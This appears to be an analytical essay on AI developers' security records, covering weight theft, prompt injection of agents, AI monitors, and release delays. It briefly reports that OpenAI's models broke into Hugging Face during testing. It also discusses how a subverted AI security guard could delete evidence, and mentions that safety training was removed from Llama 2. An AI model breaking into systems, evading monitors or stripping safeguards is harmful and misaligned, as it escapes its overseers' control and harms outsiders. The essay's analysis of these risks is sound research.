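The evidence supports releasing agents with narrow access, such as one that browses public pages without the user's accounts. Nobody has a complete fix, and a hijacked agent of that kind can do limited damage. The case is much weaker for an agent that reads strangers' messages, can see private data and acts without approval, because the tests show that a persistent attacker can sometimes get through even with safeguards on. OpenAI recommends the logged-out mode whenever a task does not need the user's accounts but leaves the choice to the user, much as Unitronics left it to water utilities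 to change their default passwords.

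## What the record predicts for AI developers

In 2022, a year before AI developers began publishing security promises, Jeffrey Ladish and Lennart Heim used older breaches to predict that the companies would struggle to protect their models. Ladish worked on security at Anthropic, and Heim studied AI governance. They wrote in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* that most attempts to secure systems this complex had failed even when the stakes were high, and gave the Manhattan Project as an example. Their other examples varied widely in cost. Pegasus, a spying tool sold to governments for millions of dollars, could take over an iPhone without its owner touching anything. In 2020, attackers who were probably teenagers manipulated a few Twitter employees and took over the accounts of Elon Musk and Bill Gates.

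By February 2024 Ladish had left Anthropic and was running Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In a talk titled *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024), he added the F-35 fighter to the list. The United States had spent more than $50 billion on the aircraft's intellectual property alone, and Chinese hackers still stole many of the designs through less secure contractors. Ladish guessed that most AI laboratories were between SL2 and SL3. He thought they might reach SL3 out of self-interest, and some might reach SL4, but not SL5, which he guessed would take about a third of a company's budget.

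His guess has held up. Nearly three years later, the December 2026 ratings put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, although both had far more money by then. Weak incentives would explain this, but so would security work that grows as fast as the companies can do it.

The breaches are weaker support than they look. Ladish and Heim chose cases in which the attackers won, so their list can't show how often attackers lose. Some of the cases are also poor evidence that managers knowingly leave gaps open. The F-35's owners badly wanted to protect it, so the theft is evidence of what a determined state can do. The train radios and Microsoft's login flaw are better precedents.

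### Central fixes and stolen weights

OpenAI and Anthropic run their leading models on computers that they or their cloud partners control, so one change can reach every customer at once. To fix the train protocol, the railways would have to replace about 70,000 devices. Late one Friday afternoon in 2026, the White House imposed export controls that shut down two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because of a reported way to bypass Fable's safeguards. No regulator could have withdrawn the train protocol so quickly. Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, describes the havoc that followed the shutdown. The more businesses come to depend on a model, the harder it will be to switch it off for a security repair.

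A developer loses this control over a stolen model. Ladish's group spent a few hundred dollars to remove the safety training from Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published, and a thief could do the same to stolen weights. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the release of a model whose weights the company planned to publish. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote, according to All Global News' *OpenAI Delays Open Model Release*.

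A developer that repairs a login flaw six months late leaves its customers exposed in the meantime. If someone copies a model's weights during that time, the repair won't protect that model, and the thief can use it for as long as it is worth running.

### New code and plenty of money

AI developers' code is young, so they should have less of the trouble Microsoft had with forgotten keys. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. But a company that adds code this fast has had little time to learn where that code fails. Its products also run on older software that other people wrote. Ladish and Heim mention the Linux kernel, which is the core of a widely used operating system and has more than 20 million lines of code.

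The companies can also afford security. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record. But Microsoft and UnitedHealth could afford security too, and both knew they were targets.

*Security Mindset*, an essay by a practitioner who has attacked and defended corporate systems since 2000, reports that the most reliable predictor of a company's security defects was how strongly its leaders supported and rewarded security work. This is one person's experience, but it is consistent with what former Microsoft employees said about pay and promotion. The essay also reports that the share price of TJX, a retailer, recovered quickly after one of the largest data breaches in history.

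### AI as a security guard

AI developers will have powerful AI to help defend their systems, which owners of the older systems did not. Shlegeris (2024), in *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, argued that this could make protection against insiders much cheaper. An AI could read every command an employee types, block the most suspicious ones and refer doubtful ones to a person. It could also carry out risky tasks when employees ask in plain English, so that employees would no longer have the access needed to do those tasks themselves. It could write very detailed permissions, which hardly anyone outside the military uses because people find them so tedious, and investigate odd events that staff have no time to look into.

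If this works, it weakens two of the usual drivers, cost and ease of use. The AI would not have to be perfect, because a spy might need a hundred attempts to fool it and the company could fire the spy after the first. However, Shlegeris was very unsure how much this would reduce the overall risk, and said the laboratories were not planning such measures at the time.

Readers of his essay raised practical objections. One pointed out that an AI can only watch what a company records, and many organisations do not record even the internet addresses their machines look up, because the volume is too large. The same reader expected employees to resist new restrictions and threaten to join a competitor. Another argued that AI guards would become the best target, because an attacker who subverted one could use it to delete evidence and accuse whoever noticed. This reader added that a company can test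 whether a new model is cleverer than the last, but may not discover a flaw in its security design until somebody breaks in.

OpenAI now uses something like the first of Shlegeris's ideas, but to watch its models rather than its staff. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that check a model's internal activity and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of the computing it covers, or about $200 million for every $1 billion spent. A rich company can afford that, but cheap AI labour has not made monitoring nearly free.

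AI helps attackers as well. Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* argues that a model that can find and fix flaws necessarily has the knowledge to exploit them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in one of the company's tests, its Astra model found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. A developer can use its best model before outsiders can, which should favour defence for a while unless someone steals the model.

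### Cost, compatibility and convenience

Cost should matter less to AI developers than to a small water utility for basic protections, and more for those at the top of RAND's scale. A reader of Ladish and Heim's essay wrote that truly secure infrastructure would require a company to design its own hardware and software, and to have every change approved by more people than the number of spies it could possibly have. If cost were the main obstacle, developers would have all the cheap protections and lack only the expensive ones. By December 2026 they did lack the expensive ones, but cost does not explain why Anthropic had also left test records unread for about three months and failed to notice that some of its filters were off.

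Externalities are probably larger than in most of the older cases, because a stolen or hijacked model could harm people who have never dealt with its developer. This suggests that developers will protect their own weights better than they protect outsiders from hijacked agents. So far, no known intrusion has reached the weights, while developers have sold agents they knew were vulnerable to prompt injection. The comparison is a little unfair because nobody knows how to remove that vulnerability completely.

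A better test would come if a court made a developer pay for the damage done by a hijacked agent. If liability matters, developers should respond by narrowing their agents' default permissions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants new AI laws to leave existing liability in place. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and both think liability alone would not be enough.

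Backward compatibility constrains AI developers less, at least for now, so they should be able to close gaps in their own services quickly but find it harder to close gaps in shared standards. OpenAI's retraining of its browser agent fits the first prediction. MCP's March and June 2025 revisions, which left authorisation optional, fit the second, and a further test will be whether MCP's new foundation makes authorisation compulsory. Older models can also bring their weaknesses into new products, as Opus 4.8 did when Anthropic used it as a fallback.

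Ease of use probably matters more than it did on the railways, because researchers work with the models every day and competitors would gladly hire them. Developers will therefore probably isolate their most dangerous work first, leave ordinary research access looser and relax the safeguards that customers dislike. In August 2026 OpenAI required its strictest controls only for Astra and for work related to hacking. It expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and planned to adjust them. That same week Anthropic released updated models, partly in response to complaints that one refused requests too readily, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). However, customers were objecting to safeguards against misuse, and they may not care how a company guards its weights.

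### Requirements and belief in the threat

Missing requirements, the driver with the best experimental support, should be a smaller problem at AI developers, which have written requirements for themselves. But a company can rewrite its own rules, so developers can be expected to meet specific rules that outsiders can check, and to revise the others when they become inconvenient.

Anthropic changed its security standard in May 2025, days before the standard applied, which fits this pattern exactly. OpenAI's record is mixed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023. But OpenAI was also tightening its actual controls then.

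Outsiders may soon be able to check more. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic has given METR and two other organisations "employee-like access" to its models. If such evaluators can also inspect how the weights are protected and publish what they find, a developer will find it harder to redefine a security measure it has not put in place.

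The leading AI developers openly treat states as a threat to their models, so disbelief is weaker in that respect. They were slower to believe that their own models might attack somebody. If disbelief still matters, developers will tend to add protections against a danger only after the first incident. OpenAI had been monitoring the training runs it considered riskiest, but it didn't require monitoring for all training and tests in which its stronger models use tools until after its models broke into Hugging Face. A source told Axios that the incident had started a broader shift in thinking at the laboratories (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

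Nobody has announced a comparable theft of weights from OpenAI or Anthropic, so this pattern predicts that the two companies will be slower to act against theft. Anthropic's latest delay is evidence against that, because Amodei gave the security of the weights as one reason for the delay and said that no specific incident had prompted it.

### Pressure to release

The older cases offer little direct evidence of schedule pressure. AI developers seem to face more of it, and their employees are describing it before the outcome is known. More than two dozen sources told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Researchers feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Fortune (2026) reports that a researcher who resigned from Anthropic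 blamed commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei conceded that commercial incentives could spur "a race to the bottom".

This testimony is free of the hindsight that affects breach investigations, but most of Mills's sources are anonymous. They were mainly worried about models escaping control, not thieves, and they feared what executives might do.

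Developers have delayed models, sometimes for months. Amodei told a Council on Foreign Relations audience that Anthropic held back its first Claude model for about six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic later held back Mythos for four months. Neither delay seems to have been prompted by concern about theft.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. The aim was to improve the model's alignment and to "improve the security guarding its model weights", according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees away from work on advancing its models. The delay itself protects the new model's weights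 from theft for now, because they do not exist yet.

In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed laws that would slow every frontier developer. One would make a company wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic is voluntarily introducing a 14-day wait, which is only about a sixth to a quarter as long. One would expect this difference if the main drawback of waiting is losing ground to competitors.

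David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). This means using regulation for a company's own benefit, usually against competitors. After Amodei's first essay, Karpf had made a related complaint in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Anthropic was already winning the race it proposed to slow. Sacks's charge is plausible for compulsory testing and risk assessments, because their fixed costs would weigh more heavily on smaller companies. It is less plausible for the waiting period, which would mostly restrict the company with the strongest model, which has often been Anthropic.

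If schedule pressure works as it appears to, developers will accept delays of a few weeks for security, but not the years that RAND's hardest measures may take. A developer that waited long enough to lose its lead would be evidence against this prediction. None had done so to secure its weights by December 2026.

### Will a developer wait for its security?

The cases on record allow a rough forecast of whether the next model to trigger a developer's promise of stronger security will be delayed because that security is not ready.

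Four cases come closest. Three of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Google's Gemini 2.5 models, went ahead in 2025. OpenAI delayed the fourth, Astra, after its hacking ability triggered the promise. Missing security then determined which work had to stop. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter controls, including better protection of the weights, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the pause began, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

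Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of a delay next time is (s + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of cases so far and s is the number that ended in a delay. One delay in four cases gives 2/6, or 33 percent. The rule assumes that every underlying rate from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely before the first case. On that assumption, there is a 90 percent chance that the true rate is between 8 and 66 percent. Other ways of counting are also defensible.

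| What counts | Delays | Estimate for the next case | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only delays mainly about theft of the weights | 0 of 4 | 17% | 1–45% |
| Astra counts as a delay | 1 of 4 | 33% | 8–66% |
| Anthropic's November 2026 delay counts too | 2 of 5 | 43% | 15–73% |
| Only Opus 4 and Astra | 1 of 2 | 50% | 14–86% |

Anthropic's November delay is a doubtful case because no written threshold required it. The last row covers the possibility that OpenAI and Google already had the protection they had promised in 2025 and so had no reason to wait. The second row seems the fairest count, so about one in three is a reasonable estimate. But the ranges are so wide that such delays could be rare or fairly common.

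The rule also ignores the order of the cases, which may matter. The three models that went ahead date from 2025, and both delays came after the attack on Hugging Face. The rule gives a 20 percent chance of delay based on the earlier cases and 75 percent based on the later ones. The developers may have changed, but five cases are too few to show that.

The probability also depends on how many cases we consider and how long a delay we count. If we start from one delay in four cases, the chance of at least one in the next four is about 72 percent. A delay of six months or more is much less likely. None of the five cases has produced one, so the rule gives 1/7, or 14 percent.

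More evidence is due in January 2027. Johnson reports that Amodei has said Anthropic could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". A second postponement because the weights were still poorly protected would be the clearest case so far of a developer delaying training over security. If training starts on time, outsiders won't be able to tell whether Anthropic's security was ready or the company simply stopped waiting unless they know which protections it added.
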